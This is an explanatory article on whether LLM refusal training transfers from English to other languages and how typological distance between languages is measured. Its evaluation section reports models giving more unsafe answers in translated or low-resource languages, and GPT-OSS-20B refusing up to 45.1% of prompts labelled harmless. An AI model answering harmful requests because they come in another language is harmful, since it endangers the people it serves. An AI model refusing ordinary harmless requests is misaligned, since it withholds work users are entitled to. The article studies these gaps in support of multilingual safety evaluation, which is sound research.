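# Cross-lingual transfer of safety training and the role of typological distance

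## Safety training, transfer between languages and the two questions

A large language model first learns to predict the next word in a huge body of text. Developers then train it to answer questions helpfully and to decline requests that could cause harm. They do most of this further training and testing in English, but people use the models in dozens of other languages. Cross-lingual transfer of safety training occurs when a model that learned to refuse harmful requests in one language also refuses them in languages where it saw few or no safety examples. Typological distance measures how much two languages differ in structural features such as word order. Researchers use it to predict how well ordinary language skills will transfer. It is less clear whether it also predicts how well refusal transfers, and the usual way to find out, translating an English safety test, has its own problems.

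### How a model learns to refuse

In pretraining, the first stage of training, developers feed the model trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words) and adjust its parameters, the numbers that determine its output, so that it predicts each next token. English dominates this text. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) gives the mixture for Meta's Llama 3 models as roughly 50% general knowledge, 25% mathematics and reasoning, 17% code and 8% multilingual tokens. Nvidia's *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) lists nineteen languages in its multilingual data, including Chinese and Japanese. According to *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026), that data made up 5% of Nvidia's mixture, which would be about a quarter of one percent per language if Nvidia had split it evenly. Not every developer publishes such figures, and *Understanding Subword Compositionality of Large Language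 Models* (2025) reports finding none for Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 or Aya Expanse.

A model that has only been pretrained will continue almost any text, including a harmful request. The simplest fix is supervised fine-tuning. Developers collect requests paired with example answers (a refusal for a harmful request, a proper answer for a harmless one) and train the model to reproduce those answers token by token. The procedure is the same as in pretraining, but the set of texts is far smaller and more carefully chosen.

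In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI described in 2022, human raters see several answers to the same request and mark which they prefer. Developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict those preferences as a score. The language model then writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring answers more probable, usually with a penalty for moving too far from the starting model. If the raters compared only English answers, the reward model's scores for Thai answers are extrapolated from English.

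Direct preference optimization (DPO) does not use a separate reward model. Each training item contains a request, a chosen answer and a rejected answer. Let *c* be the change in the log-probability of the chosen answer since training began, and *r* the same change for the rejected answer. DPO trains the model to increase *c* − *r*, and the training signal weakens as this difference grows. Few languages have such answer pairs for safety training. *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models* (2026) introduced a set for twelve European languages because safety training in English did not reliably carry over to the others.

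If the safety data contain no Swahili, a model can still learn to refuse Swahili requests from English examples. The same parameters process every language, and pretraining tends to give sentences with the same meaning partly similar internal activations, so training on an English safety example also changes computations that the model uses for Swahili requests. If the model represents a harmful request similarly in both languages, the refusal transfers without further training. But when pretraining included little Swahili, the representation may be too imprecise to trigger a refusal and still clear enough for the model to give a usable answer to the harmful request.

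Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages*, reviewed 50 studies and identified limited pretraining coverage as the main bottleneck in several of them. More safety training in well-resourced languages does not necessarily solve this problem. *Who Bridges Safety?* (2026) reports that such training did not reliably protect other languages unless the data included them too. Most developers say little about which languages their safety training covers. Yong, Ermis and colleagues (2025), in *The State of Multilingual LLM Safety Research*, looked at 24 leading models with published system reports. Twenty of the models had wide multilingual support, but only five of the 24 reports described safety training and adversarial testing in several languages.

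### What the tests count

In a safety test, a model receives a list of harmful requests, and a judge (a person or, more often, another model) labels each answer safe or unsafe. The attack success rate is the share of harmful requests that receive an unsafe answer. Over-refusal is the share of harmless requests that the model declines. The example below gives results for a hypothetical model on 200 harmful and 100 harmless requests, first in English and then in a careful translation.

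| Outcome | English | Second language |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful request, refusal | 190 | 130 |
| Harmful request, unsafe answer | 10 | 40 |
| Harmful request, confused or irrelevant answer | 0 | 30 |
| Harmless request, refusal | 6 | 9 |

The attack success rate rises from 5% to 20%, and over-refusal from 6% to 9%. Transfer loss is the drop in a score between the training language and the test language on matched items. Here the share of harmful requests that get no unsafe answer falls from 95% to 80%, a loss of 15 points. If only refusals are counted, the share falls from 95% to 65%, which is twice the loss. The difference comes from 30 answers in which the model seems not to have understood the request. These answers are harmless, but they are not evidence of safety training, and a later model that is better at the language might answer those requests in full.

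Evaluations should report over-refusal alongside the attack success rate, because a model that refuses everything gets a perfect score on harmful prompts. In *How I Aligned Your Model*, Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag (2026) tested eight open models in up to 60 languages. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B gave unsafe answers to 0.5% or fewer of the plain harmful prompts, whether original, translated or localized. But it also refused 31.8% of the prompts labelled harmless in one of their two collections and 45.1% in the other. Some of those refusals may have been reasonable, since the speakers who checked the prompts agreed with only 65% of the harmless labels.

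Averages over languages also hide large differences between them. Yong and colleagues recalculated published harmlessness scores for several models from 2022 and 2023. Vicuna, an early open chatbot, averaged 69.3 out of 100 over ten languages but scored 18.4 in Bengali. ChatGPT had a higher average than Google's PaLM-2 but a lower score in its worst language.

Resource level, the amount of text in a language available for training, is usually divided into three grades. Yoo, Rozen and Harris (2026), in *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space*, graded languages by their share of pages in Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. They counted a share above 1% as high, 0.1% to 1% as medium, and anything lower as low. Others start from a six-class scale that goes back to Joshi and colleagues. *MLAIRE* (2026), for example, counts classes 0 to 2 as low, 3 as medium,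 and 4 and 5 as high. Papers can grade the same language differently. Korean, with a Common Crawl share of 0.84%, is medium-resource for Yoo and colleagues, but *M-GATE* (2026) puts it in the top tier because the leading laboratories invest in it. Indonesian, at 1.10%, is high-resource for Yoo and colleagues but below the top tier in *M-GATE*.

Estimates of a language's share of the web vary with the source and with what is counted. English was the language of 49.5% of websites in August 2026, according to W3Techs' *Historical trends in the usage statistics of content languages for websites* (2026). The observatory OBDILCI, which estimates pages instead of sites, puts English at about 20% and Chinese at 19%, but Chinese falls below 3% in its figures for the million most visited sites. Researchers use these figures when a developer won't disclose how much of a model's training data is in each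 language, though the figures don't measure any particular model's data.

### The two questions

The first question is whether refusal weakens as languages grow more distant from English. A correlation between the two would not be enough to answer it, because distant languages can also have less text. Dutch is close to English and has plenty of text, while Burmese is distant and has little. Across a sample of such languages, refusal would weaken with distance even if the shortage of text were the only cause. Evidence that refusal transfers well can mislead for the same reason. *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* (2026) objects that earlier evidence for a shared refusal mechanism came from languages that were diverse in structure but not in resources.

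The second question is whether translated tests undercount risk, meaning they show a lower rate of unsafe answers than users of the language would get. People use "undercount" for at least three different faults, which need separate names.

*English standing in for another language.* A developer who tests a model's safety only in English can underestimate or overestimate the risk in other languages. Neuwinger and colleagues tested models on 200 English prompts from HarmBench, a standard collection of harmful requests, and on translated versions of them. Olmo-3.1-32B-Instruct, an open model, gave no unsafe answers in English, but its average rate in translation was 13.7%. The rate for Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct fell from 13.0% in English to 5.3% in translation. The comparison is imperfect because the translated versions also reword the key terms of each request, but neither model's translated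 rate could have been predicted from its English rate.

Some tests use translated prompts in place of local ones, so they run in the user's language but their content comes from English. XSafety is a typical case. *Multilingual Safety Alignment via Self-Distillation* (2026) reports that XSafety's developers took 2,800 queries on 14 safety issues from existing single-language collections and produced versions in ten languages, including Chinese and Japanese, using machine translation and two rounds of professional proofreading. This process secures the wording but cannot add a harm that was missing from the source. For example, Yong and colleagues mention that "banana" is an insult in South-East Asia for people of Asian descent who seem to have taken on Western values. A translator of an English test would have no reason to include it.

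Local prompts do not always produce higher attack success rates. When Neuwinger and colleagues replaced generic terms in their translated HarmBench prompts with local groups, events and institutions, the average rate fell for seven of the eight models. But they also report failures that appeared only with the localized prompts, so a translated test can miss failures even when its average rate is higher.

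Even if the prompts are right, the judge may mislabel the answers. Let *p* be the true rate of unsafe answers, *s* the share of them that the judge catches, and *f* the share of safe answers that it wrongly flags. The measured rate is then *sp* + *f*(1 − *p*). Suppose a model's true rate is 20% in both languages and the judge wrongly flags 2% of safe answers in each. If the judge catches 95% of unsafe answers in English but 70% in the second language, the measured rates are 20.6% and 15.6%. The model then looks safer in the second language because the judge misses more unsafe answers there. Yoo and colleagues, who used a single model to score answers in nine languages, warn that its accuracy may differ between them and bias the results. Someone who reads the language has to check the labels, since better prompts or translations would not correct this error.

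### Where the research is, and why Chinese and Japanese matter

Research on the safety of language models concentrates on English. Yong and colleagues collected nearly 300 papers from 2020 to 2024 whose abstracts contained "safe" or "safety", all from conferences and workshops of the Association for Computational Linguistics, the main scholarly body for language processing. They discarded the 28% that were not about language-model safety and recorded which languages the rest studied. English appeared nearly ten times as often as Chinese, which came second. Most other languages appeared mainly in papers that compared many languages. Afrikaans, for instance, appeared in one paper, along with about thirty other languages. Half of the English-only papers did not state that they studied English.

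Yong and colleagues describe the gap as growing, and it did grow in absolute numbers. English-only papers outnumbered all others by 5 in 2020 and by 83 in 2024. But their share of the total barely changed between 2023 and 2024, staying at about three quarters (26 English-only papers and 8 others in 2023, 118 and 35 in 2024). The survey leaves out the large machine-learning conferences and papers without peer review, and it stops before the sharp increase in multilingual work in 2025 and 2026.

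Chinese and Japanese are useful test cases because they differ greatly from English but count as high-resource languages on the Common Crawl scale, whereas languages distant from English usually have little training text. Chinese uses a non-alphabetic script without spaces between words, and its verbs do not conjugate. Japanese puts the verb at the end of the sentence, marks the role of each noun with a particle, and mixes three scripts. Models should refuse harmful requests less reliably in these two languages than in Spanish or German if distance from English governs refusal, but about as reliably if the amount of training text does.

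Most existing safety data are in English or Chinese, as Yong and colleagues note, so a model may have seen many Chinese examples of refusal and hardly any Japanese ones. Strong refusal in Chinese and weak refusal in Japanese would therefore suggest that safety examples matter more than text in general, although the difference could also come from word order, which is further from English in Japanese than in Chinese. Yoo and colleagues point out that Qwen3, which comes from a Chinese laboratory, probably learned from more Chinese text than the Common Crawl share implies, so a result for Chinese on Qwen3 may not hold for a model built in California.

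## How the distance between two languages is measured

Researchers usually measure a language's distance from English with URIEL, a database of language features. *URIEL and lang2vec* (Littell, Mortensen and colleagues, 2017) introduced the database and lang2vec, a small program for querying it. *A Reproducibility Study on Quantifying Language Similarity* (Toossi, Huai and colleagues, 2024) reports that URIEL had 198 citations by February 2024, but that gaps in its data make many of its distances unreliable.

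### What URIEL records

URIEL merges existing reference works. The World Atlas of Language Structures (WALS) and Syntactic Structures of the World's Languages (SSWL) supply facts about grammar. Ethnologue, a catalogue of languages, describes grammar in short formulaic prose, so Littell and colleagues searched its text for phrases such as "adjective before noun". PHOIBLE lists the speech sounds of each language, and Glottolog provides its family tree and location.

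Each language is represented as a vector, a row of numbers between 0 and 1, where 1 generally means that the language has a feature and 0 that it doesn't. A feature with several possible values, such as word order, is split into several yes/no columns. The documentation on PyPI's *lang2vec* page lists English with a 1 for subject-verb-object order and a 0 for subject-object-verb order. A language that regularly uses both orders gets a 1 in both columns. Where sources disagree, the user can average their values or take the union, which is 1 if any source has a 1.

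Researchers then compare the vectors of two languages, one kind of feature at a time. *Choosing Transfer Languages for Cross-Lingual Learning* (2019) defines the distances roughly as follows.

| Distance | What it compares |
|---|---|
| Syntactic | Grammar, such as whether the subject comes before the verb (103 features, from WALS, SSWL and Ethnologue) |
| Phonological | General properties of the sound system (28 features, from WALS and Ethnologue) |
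| Inventory | Which classes of sound a language has, such as voiced uvulars (158 features, from PHOIBLE) |
| Genetic | Positions in Glottolog's tree of language families |
| Geographic | The shortest path over the Earth's surface between the two languages' locations, as a fraction of the longest possible |

A sixth measure, featural distance, combines all of these features. "Typological distance" usually means the syntactic distance or some mixture of the structural ones, but researchers use the term loosely. In *Identifying the Correlation Between Language Distance and Cross-Lingual Transfer*, Philippy, Guo and Haddadan (2023) count geographic distance as typological and list phonological distance separately.

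Genetic and geographic distance are not very informative about Chinese and Japanese in particular. English shares no language family with Chinese, Japanese or Swahili, so all three are at the maximum distance from it under the family vectors. Geographic distance is based on a single point per language. *Modality Matching Matters* objects that URIEL places English near London although most English speakers live elsewhere.

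### The formula and a toy example

For yes/no features the calculation needs only three counts. Let *m* and *n* be the number of features that each language has, and *s* the number that both have. Their cosine similarity is *s* / √(*mn*), which is 1 if the two vectors match exactly and 0 if the languages have no feature in common. The distance is the angle between the vectors as a fraction of a right angle:

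distance = (2/π) · arccos(*s* / √(*mn*))

For values between 0 and 1, the dot product of the vectors replaces *s* and their lengths replace √*m* and √*n*.

The documentation for URIEL and lang2vec gives two different formulas, the angular one and cosine distance, which is 1 minus the similarity. To work out which one produced the published numbers, Toossi and colleagues recalculated the distances for all 16 million language pairs. The angular formula, applied to union vectors, reproduced 93.4% of the syntactic distances to two decimal places, and the cosine formula reproduced 23.9%. Papers that use URIEL's ready-made values, including one by Philippy and colleagues, often still describe them as cosine distances. The difference matters when comparing values across papers, because a similarity of 0.77 gives a distance of 0.23 by the cosine formula and 0.44 by the angular one.

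The table below is a toy example with eight features, chosen and filled in by hand. It does not reproduce URIEL's entries.

| Feature | English | German | Chinese | Japanese | Swahili |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object after verb | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Object before verb | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Prepositions | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Postpositions | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Case marking on noun phrases | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
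| Articles | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Verb agrees with subject | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Adjective before noun | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Features present | 5 | 7 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Features shared with English | – | 5 | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| Toy distance from English | 0 | 0.36 | 0.44 | 0.86 | 0.44 |

German has a 1 for both verb orders because the object follows the verb in simple main clauses and precedes it in subordinate ones. For Chinese, dividing the 3 shared features by √(5 × 3) gives a cosine of 0.775, which corresponds to an angle of 39.2 degrees, or 0.44 of a right angle.

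People call both Chinese and Japanese "distant from English", but by this measure Japanese is about twice as far away. Chinese has the same basic verb-object order as English, and the differences between them in this table are that Chinese has no articles and no verb agreement. Japanese has the opposite order and differs from English in every other row except adjective order. For instance, it uses postpositions, which work like prepositions but follow the noun. A researcher who attributed weak refusal in both languages to distance would be attributing it to different grammatical differences in each. The distance between Chinese and Japanese is 0.81, nearly as large as between English and Japanese.

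Swahili and Chinese are equally far from English, but for different reasons. Swahili puts adjectives after the noun, while Chinese lacks the subject-verb agreement that English and Swahili share. If a model handled adjective order well but missing agreement poorly, it would have more trouble with Chinese than with Swahili.

The toy values are not on URIEL's scale and can't stand in for its distances, because they come from eight features picked to illustrate a contrast, while URIEL uses about a hundred. For example, *URIEL+* (Khan, Shipton and colleagues, 2024) gives URIEL's syntactic distance between English and French as 0.46, which is more than the toy distance between English and Chinese.

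### Where the numbers go wrong

After merging their sources for URIEL, Littell and colleagues had syntactic information on 2,654 languages, but only 34% of the feature values for those languages were filled in. Slovak had no syntactic features, although its grammar resembles that of Czech. They therefore offered a second set of vectors with the gaps filled. They estimated each missing value by a weighted vote among the ten most similar languages, judged by family, location and known features. This method recovered 92.93% of the known values that they held back as a test. They acknowledge the risk that a neighbouring language may have a very different grammar, as Hungarian does from Slovak.

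The ready-made distances don't seem to use these filled-in vectors. Toossi and colleagues came closest to reproducing them by replacing each missing value with 0, which also means that a language lacks the feature. A gap in the records then looks like a difference in grammar. If the toy table had no information on Swahili prepositions or verb agreement, the distance from English would rise from 0.44 to 0.70.

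For a language with no data in a category, the best match was a row of all 1s, so two such languages come out as identical. Toossi and colleagues found that 1,251 of the 4,005 languages (31%) had no data on structural features.

URIEL's distances can be implausible even for familiar languages. Many linguists treat Croatian and Serbian as varieties of one language, but URIEL's syntactic distance between them was 0.71, well above the figure for English and French.

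Incomplete grammatical records are a particular problem for research on refusal. Part of a poorly documented language's apparent distance from English may reflect gaps in its records, and such languages also tend to have little training text. Resource level could therefore produce a correlation between distance and refusal in two ways, through the model's training data and through the distance measure itself. This should be less of a problem for Chinese and Japanese, which linguists have described in great detail.

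Even with better records, the features would still need weights. In *Analysing The Impact Of Linguistic Features On Cross-Lingual Transfer*, Dolicki and Spanakis (2021) object that every WALS feature counts equally in the total, though some matter more than others for a given task. Related features also count several times. *Modality Matching Matters* gives the example of word order, where the columns for subject-object-verb and subject-verb-object order are strongly related but the formula treats them as independent evidence. The toy table has the same problem. Without the rows for "object before verb" and "postpositions", which largely repeat other rows, Japanese drops from 0.86 to 0.80 and German from 0.36 to 0.27, while Chinese does not change.

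Coding decisions have similar effects. Chinese puts location words such as "on top" after the noun, and some linguists call them postpositions. Changing the postposition cell for Chinese to 1 would make its distance from English 0.53 and reduce its distance from Japanese from 0.81 to 0.67.

### URIEL+ and Grambank

Khan and colleagues built URIEL+ to address some of these faults. They added data from five databases. The most important for grammar is Grambank, which has syntactic and morphological information on about 2,500 languages. The original URIEL had no separate category for morphology, the structure of words. The number of languages with some syntactic data rose from 2,269 to 3,730. When a value in one database implied a value in another, they filled in or merged the columns. For example, a language with an article before the noun must also have a "yes" for Grambank's question about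 prenominal articles.

Adding databases brings in new features as well as new values, and 87% of the values in the combined table are missing. URIEL+ offers three methods for filling them in. To compare these methods, Khan and colleagues deleted 20% of the known values and tried to restore them. The best method, SoftImpute, which looks for a few underlying patterns in the table, restored 88.8% correctly. But filling each gap from the feature's average restored 80.2% correctly, and SoftImpute missed 27% of the features that languages had.

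URIEL+ calculates distances on request, lets users choose the formula and features, and reports how complete and consistent the underlying records are. If two languages have no data in common, it returns no distance unless the user chooses to fill the gaps. Croatian and Serbian now have a syntactic distance of 0.00 and no phonological distance, where URIEL had 0.83. The distance between English and French barely changed, from 0.46 to 0.45.

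It is less clear whether URIEL+ distances match linguists' judgments better than URIEL distances do. Khan and colleagues compared both sets of distances for 20 pairs of indigenous languages of Central and South America with a measure that linguists had designed to account for dependent features. The rank correlation with that measure was −0.05 for URIEL and 0.19 for URIEL+, and the difference was not statistically significant. The pooled distance in URIEL+ is also weighted heavily towards grammar, with 607 grammatical features and 193 for sound.

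Some researchers use Grambank directly because its records are more complete. Rice, Marashian and colleagues (2025) report in *Untangling the Influence of Typology, Data and Model Architecture* that 24% of Grambank's values are missing, compared with over 80% in WALS. They dropped the languages and features with the most gaps, which left only 4% of the remaining values to fill in but also removed the worst-documented languages from the study.

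*Modality Matching Matters* proposes more thorough changes. It groups related grammatical features so that each group counts as one underlying trait, represents family relationships in a space suited to trees, and replaces each language's single point on the map with the distribution of its speakers across countries. Samardzic, Gutierrez-Vasques and colleagues (2022) proposed alternatives to URIEL's syntactic distance that are based on text instead of grammar books. *Learning Language Representations for Typology Prediction* (2017) also used text, training a translation model that learned a vector for each of 1,017 languages. Lang2vec includes these vectors but not one for English, so they can't be used to measure a language's distance from English.

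### Script, shared tokens and closeness inside a model

Neither URIEL nor URIEL+ contains any information on writing systems, and languages with similar scripts don't always have similar grammar. Hindi and Urdu have nearly the same grammar but different scripts, while Turkish and English both use the Latin alphabet but order their sentences differently. Japanese borrows thousands of characters from Chinese, so the two look related on the page despite their distance of 0.81 in the toy example. This matters when comparing refusal in Chinese and Japanese, because a model could transfer something between them through shared characters that it could not transfer through shared syntax.

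Shared characters help a model only if its tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, produces the same pieces in both languages. One simple measure of tokenizer overlap is the number of tokens that appear in both languages' texts divided by the number that appear in either. The overlap depends on script, borrowed words, names and the tokenizer itself. A developer can change it by retraining the tokenizer, without changing the grammar of either language. Rice and colleagues, who measured overlap in whole words, accordingly grouped it with dataset properties, separately from typology.

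Researchers measure a different kind of distance inside a model by feeding it matching sentences in two languages and comparing the activations. A common measure, centered kernel alignment (CKA), calculates how similar each sentence's activations are to those of every other sentence in the same language, then compares the two languages' patterns of similarity. A value of 1 means that the sentences are related to each other in the same way in both languages, even if the activations themselves lie in different directions.

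Zhou, Salhan and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training*, used CKA to compare small models that had each learned only one language. English and German scored 0.82, and Chinese and Arabic scored 0.64. When they shuffled the sentences so that translations no longer lined up, the averages fell below 0.2. Across 36 language pairs, CKA tended to be lower where URIEL's syntactic distance was greater. The rank correlation was −0.64, a clear relationship that still leaves plenty of room for exceptions. When they gave later words more weight, English and Chinese scored 0.82, not far below English and French at 0.86.

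CKA also rose steadily as the models' training text grew from 5 to 1,000 megabytes. Representational closeness therefore depends on resource level as well as grammar, and the same two languages can be close in one model and far apart in another. Representational closeness is probably more relevant to refusal, which relies on similar representations to transfer. But a researcher who explains good transfer by close representations still has to explain why the representations are close. Zhou and colleagues also warn that a few dominant components of the activations can largely determine the CKA score.

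Some researchers combine several measures into a single distance. In *Language Distances are Practical for Equitable Cross-Lingual Transfer*, Ng, Rifandi and colleagues (2026) averaged typological, genetic, geographic, script and vocabulary distances with the difference in the size of two languages' Wikipedias. They wanted to choose a good language to train on, which doesn't require knowing which of these differences affects transfer. But if refusal rates fell as such an average rose, the average alone wouldn't reveal whether the cause was grammar, script or a shortage of text.

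## How transfer loss grows with distance in ordinary language tasks

Researchers have studied cross-lingual transfer since at least 2012. Several experiments from 2019 used Multilingual BERT (mBERT), a model that Google had pretrained on text in 104 languages. mBERT turns a sentence into vectors and doesn't write answers as a chatbot does. Researchers fine-tune it to label words or sentences. In a zero-shot experiment, all the labelled training examples are in one language, usually English, and the test sentences are in another.

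*How Do Multilingual Encoders Learn Cross-lingual Representation?* (2022) reports mBERT's scores for named entity recognition, the task of finding and labelling names in a text. The loss below compares training on English with training on the test language, so a harder test in one language does not by itself count as a loss.

| Test language | Trained on that language | Trained on English | Loss |
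|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 87.38 | 74.96 | 12.4 |
| German | 82.82 | 69.56 | 13.3 |
| Dutch | 90.94 | 77.57 | 13.4 |
| Chinese | 93.17 | 51.90 | 41.3 |

The loss for Chinese is about three times that for each of the other languages. But Chinese is the only one of the four not written in the Latin alphabet, so we can't use the table to separate the effect of grammar from that of script. The loss also doesn't grow with distance among the three European languages. Dutch and German are more closely related to English than Spanish is, but their losses were slightly larger.

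### Studies of distance since 2019

Pires, Schlinger and Garrette (2019), in *How multilingual is Multilingual BERT?*, found that mBERT could transfer a task between languages with different scripts, but transfer worked best between typologically similar languages. They tested named-entity recognition and part-of-speech tagging, which labels each word as a noun, verb and so on. According to Dolicki and Spanakis's summary, they grouped languages by six word-order features, and performance improved with the number of features the two languages shared. The share of word pieces the two languages had in common made little difference to mBERT's performance, although it mattered a great deal for the original BERT, which was trained only on English.

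Tran and Bisazza, also in 2019, reached a different result for dependency parsing, in which a model identifies the grammatical links between words. Syntactic distance didn't correlate with performance in their experiments, according to Dolicki and Spanakis. This is surprising because parsing should depend on grammar at least as much as tagging does.

*Choosing Transfer Languages for Cross-Lingual Learning* ranked possible training languages with gradient-boosted decision trees, a series of small decision trees in which each one corrects the errors of those before it. It covered machine translation, tagging, parsing and entity linking (matching a name in a text to a database entry), using a separate model for each task and no multilingual pretraining. Syntactic distance was the fourth most useful of the ranking system's ten inputs, behind word overlap, genetic distance and geographic distance.

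Later studies used larger models and more languages. Rice and colleagues describe two of them. Lauscher and colleagues (2020) found that transfer from English, the only source language they used, correlated with linguistic proximity. De Vries and colleagues (2022) found that XLM-R, a successor to mBERT, performed almost three times better after fine-tuning on a suitable source language than on an unsuitable one. They attributed much of this difference to linguistic similarity but did not examine differences between the datasets. According to Ng and colleagues, Blaschke and colleagues (2025) confirmed on a larger scale that distance predicts cross-lingual performance.

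### Tagging suffers from distance far more than inference does

Dolicki and Spanakis compared tasks by fine-tuning XLM-R on each available language in turn and testing it on all the others. They used nearly 30 languages for tagging, 37 for named entities and 15 for natural language inference, in which the model reads two sentences and decides whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. The table shows how much accuracy fell in some languages when the model was trained on the best other language instead of the language being tested.

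| Test language | Tagging: own language | Tagging: best other | Loss | Inference: own language | Inference: best other | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 98.0% | 89.7% (Dutch) | 8.3 | 76.3% | 75.7% (French) | 0.6 |
| Bulgarian | 99.1% | 91.0% (French) | 8.1 | 74.7% | 75.9% (Thai) | −1.2 |
| Turkish | 96.0% | 80.5% (Hindi) | 15.5 | 73.5% | 72.5% (Thai) | 1.0 |
| Arabic | 96.6% | 74.4% (Hebrew) | 22.2 | 71.8% | 71.3% (Bulgarian) | 0.5 |
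| Vietnamese | 92.5% | 63.3% (French) | 29.2 | 74.0% | 73.9% (Bulgarian) | 0.1 |
| Chinese | 96.6% | 66.2% (Japanese) | 30.4 | 74.9% | 74.8% (Thai) | 0.1 |

Chinese lost 30 points in tagging and almost nothing in inference. The lower inference scores leave less room for a loss, but guessing among the three possible answers would still give only about 33%. Five of the 15 languages in the inference set did better with training data from another language than with their own. Japanese was not in that set, but it had the largest tagging loss. Its best source was Chinese, which gave an accuracy of 55.3%, compared with 98.0% for training on Japanese.

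Word order is probably a large part of the explanation. A tagger can use a word's position to predict whether it is a noun or a verb, which causes errors in a language with a different order. Inference depends more on what the two sentences mean. When Dolicki and Spanakis tried to predict accuracy from one group of grammatical features at a time, word order was the best predictor for tagging and named entities but the fourth best for inference, where verb features did better.

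Their correlations between syntactic distance and accuracy follow the same order, at −0.29 for tagging, −0.18 for named entities and −0.16 for inference. These correlations are weak. Even for tagging, syntactic distance alone accounts for about 9% of the variation in accuracy, and geographic distance correlated more strongly (−0.38).

The amount of text shows the opposite pattern. Dolicki and Spanakis report that Hu and colleagues (2020) compared the size of each language's Wikipedia with task scores in that language and found a correlation of about 0.80 for two sentence-classification tasks, one of them the same inference task, and 0.30 for tagging and named entities. Refusal seems more like classifying a sentence than tagging its words, since the model has to judge what the whole request means. If that analogy holds, the amount of training text should matter more for refusal than word order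 does.

### One distance or many features

A single distance between two languages doesn't show which features differ. Dolicki and Spanakis therefore trained two kinds of predictor, one that received only URIEL's syntactic distance and one that received the separate WALS features of both languages. Predictions from the distance were typically off by 10 points of accuracy in tagging, 12 in named-entity recognition and 4 in inference. With separate features, the errors fell to 4.2, 4.7 and 0.8 points.

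Part of this advantage may have little to do with how the two languages are related, because accuracy also depends on how difficult the test language is for the model. A predictor can learn that scores on Japanese are usually low if its features identify Japanese, but it cannot learn this from a distance, which is a property of the pair. The comparison also provides no specific evidence about Chinese or Japanese, the two languages of most interest here, because Dolicki and Spanakis removed all pairs containing either language because of data problems.

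Rice and colleagues repeated the comparison for tagging with 18 source and 20 target languages, limiting each source to 2,000 lines of training data. They then trained systems to rank the sources for each target. A system scores 1 if it puts the five best sources in the right order.

| Information given to the ranking system | Score for XLM-R | Score for mBERT |
|---|---|---|
| URIEL distances only | 0.643 | 0.625 |
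| Separate URIEL features | 0.670 | 0.689 |
| URIEL distances and dataset properties | 0.755 | 0.654 |
| Separate URIEL features and dataset properties | 0.782 | 0.680 |

The dataset properties were word overlap and measures of vocabulary diversity. For XLM-R, they helped more than separate features did. The score for XLM-R reached 0.827 with the dataset properties and features from Grambank, the more complete grammar database. Separate features helped most for an older type of model without multilingual pretraining, raising the score from 0.385 to 0.721. All the systems also received genetic and geographic distance, and genetic distance was the most useful single input for both XLM-R and mBERT.

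The cap of 2,000 lines equalizes the labelled examples for the task, but not the amount of text in each language that XLM-R and mBERT were pretrained on. This pretraining imbalance is the larger worry when interpreting a correlation with distance.

### Separating distance from data

A regression can estimate the effect of distance among languages with similar amounts of text. For a model trained on a task in English, one could write:

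loss = *a* + *b* · distance − *c* · log(data) + *d* · script + error

"Data" is the amount of pretraining text in the test language. The logarithm means that going from 1 to 10 gigabytes counts as much as going from 10 to 100. "Script" is 1 if the language uses a different writing system from English and 0 otherwise. The coefficient *b* is the extra loss for each unit of distance when comparing languages with the same script and the same amount of text. Without the data term, *b* also includes any loss due to a shortage of text in distant languages.

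The eight languages below are invented. They all use the same script, and each has either plenty of training text or little.

| Language | Distance from English | Training text | Loss (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 | Plenty | 4 |
| B | 0.3 | Plenty | 5 |
| C | 0.4 | Plenty | 6 |
| D | 0.7 | Plenty | 9 |
| E | 0.3 | Little | 23 |
| F | 0.6 | Little | 26 |
| G | 0.7 | Little | 27 |
| H | 0.8 | Little | 28 |

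A regression on distance alone gives a loss of 1 + 30 · distance, with a correlation of 0.63, so a language 0.1 further from English appears to lose three more points. Adding the data term gives 2 + 10 · distance, plus 18 points if the language has little text, and this fits all eight languages exactly. Distance still has an effect, but only a third as large as it first appeared. The rest of the apparent effect arose because the languages with little text were, on average, further from English (0.6 against 0.4).

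Languages D and E are especially useful in this example because D is distant but has plenty of text, while E is close but has little. Without them, the remaining languages would all be either close and well-resourced or distant and poorly resourced. If the losses contained some random measurement error, removing D and E would make the estimate of *b* about 2.6 times as uncertain. Chinese and Japanese, like D, are distant languages with plenty of text.

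The regression needs an accurate measure of how much text each language has. Suppose a researcher wrongly recorded F as having plenty of text. The estimated effect of distance would almost double, from 10 to 19, because the regression would again attribute to distance some of the loss that the shortage caused. Substitute measures such as Wikipedia size are bound to contain some such errors, so a distance effect that remains after the adjustment may still be too large.

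Zhou and colleagues compared single-language models that had each learned from the same amount of text, so they didn't have to adjust for it afterwards. The models' internal representations were still less alike where syntactic distance was greater. Adding distance to a regression that already included model quality raised the explained variation by 19 percentage points. This is some of the best evidence that distance has an effect of its own, but it concerns the similarity of representations. Zhou and colleagues didn't test whether a model fine-tuned on a task in one language could do it in another.

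### Predicting transfer between 24 languages

Harmsen, Garst and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Compute Cross-Lingual Transferability Estimation Using Typological Feature Proxies*, tested how much of the transfer between languages they could predict from grammar databases alone. They took their transfer scores from ATLAS, where Longpre and colleagues measured how much pretraining on one language helps a model with another. This differs from transfer through fine-tuning on a task, but it let them study 24 languages in both directions, or 552 ordered pairs.

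They predicted the scores with a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, using 387 features from Grambank and WALS. For each language in turn, they hid every pair involving that language, trained the forest on the other pairs and predicted the hidden scores. The Pearson correlation between predicted and actual scores was 0.705, and the predictions accounted for 49% of the variation.

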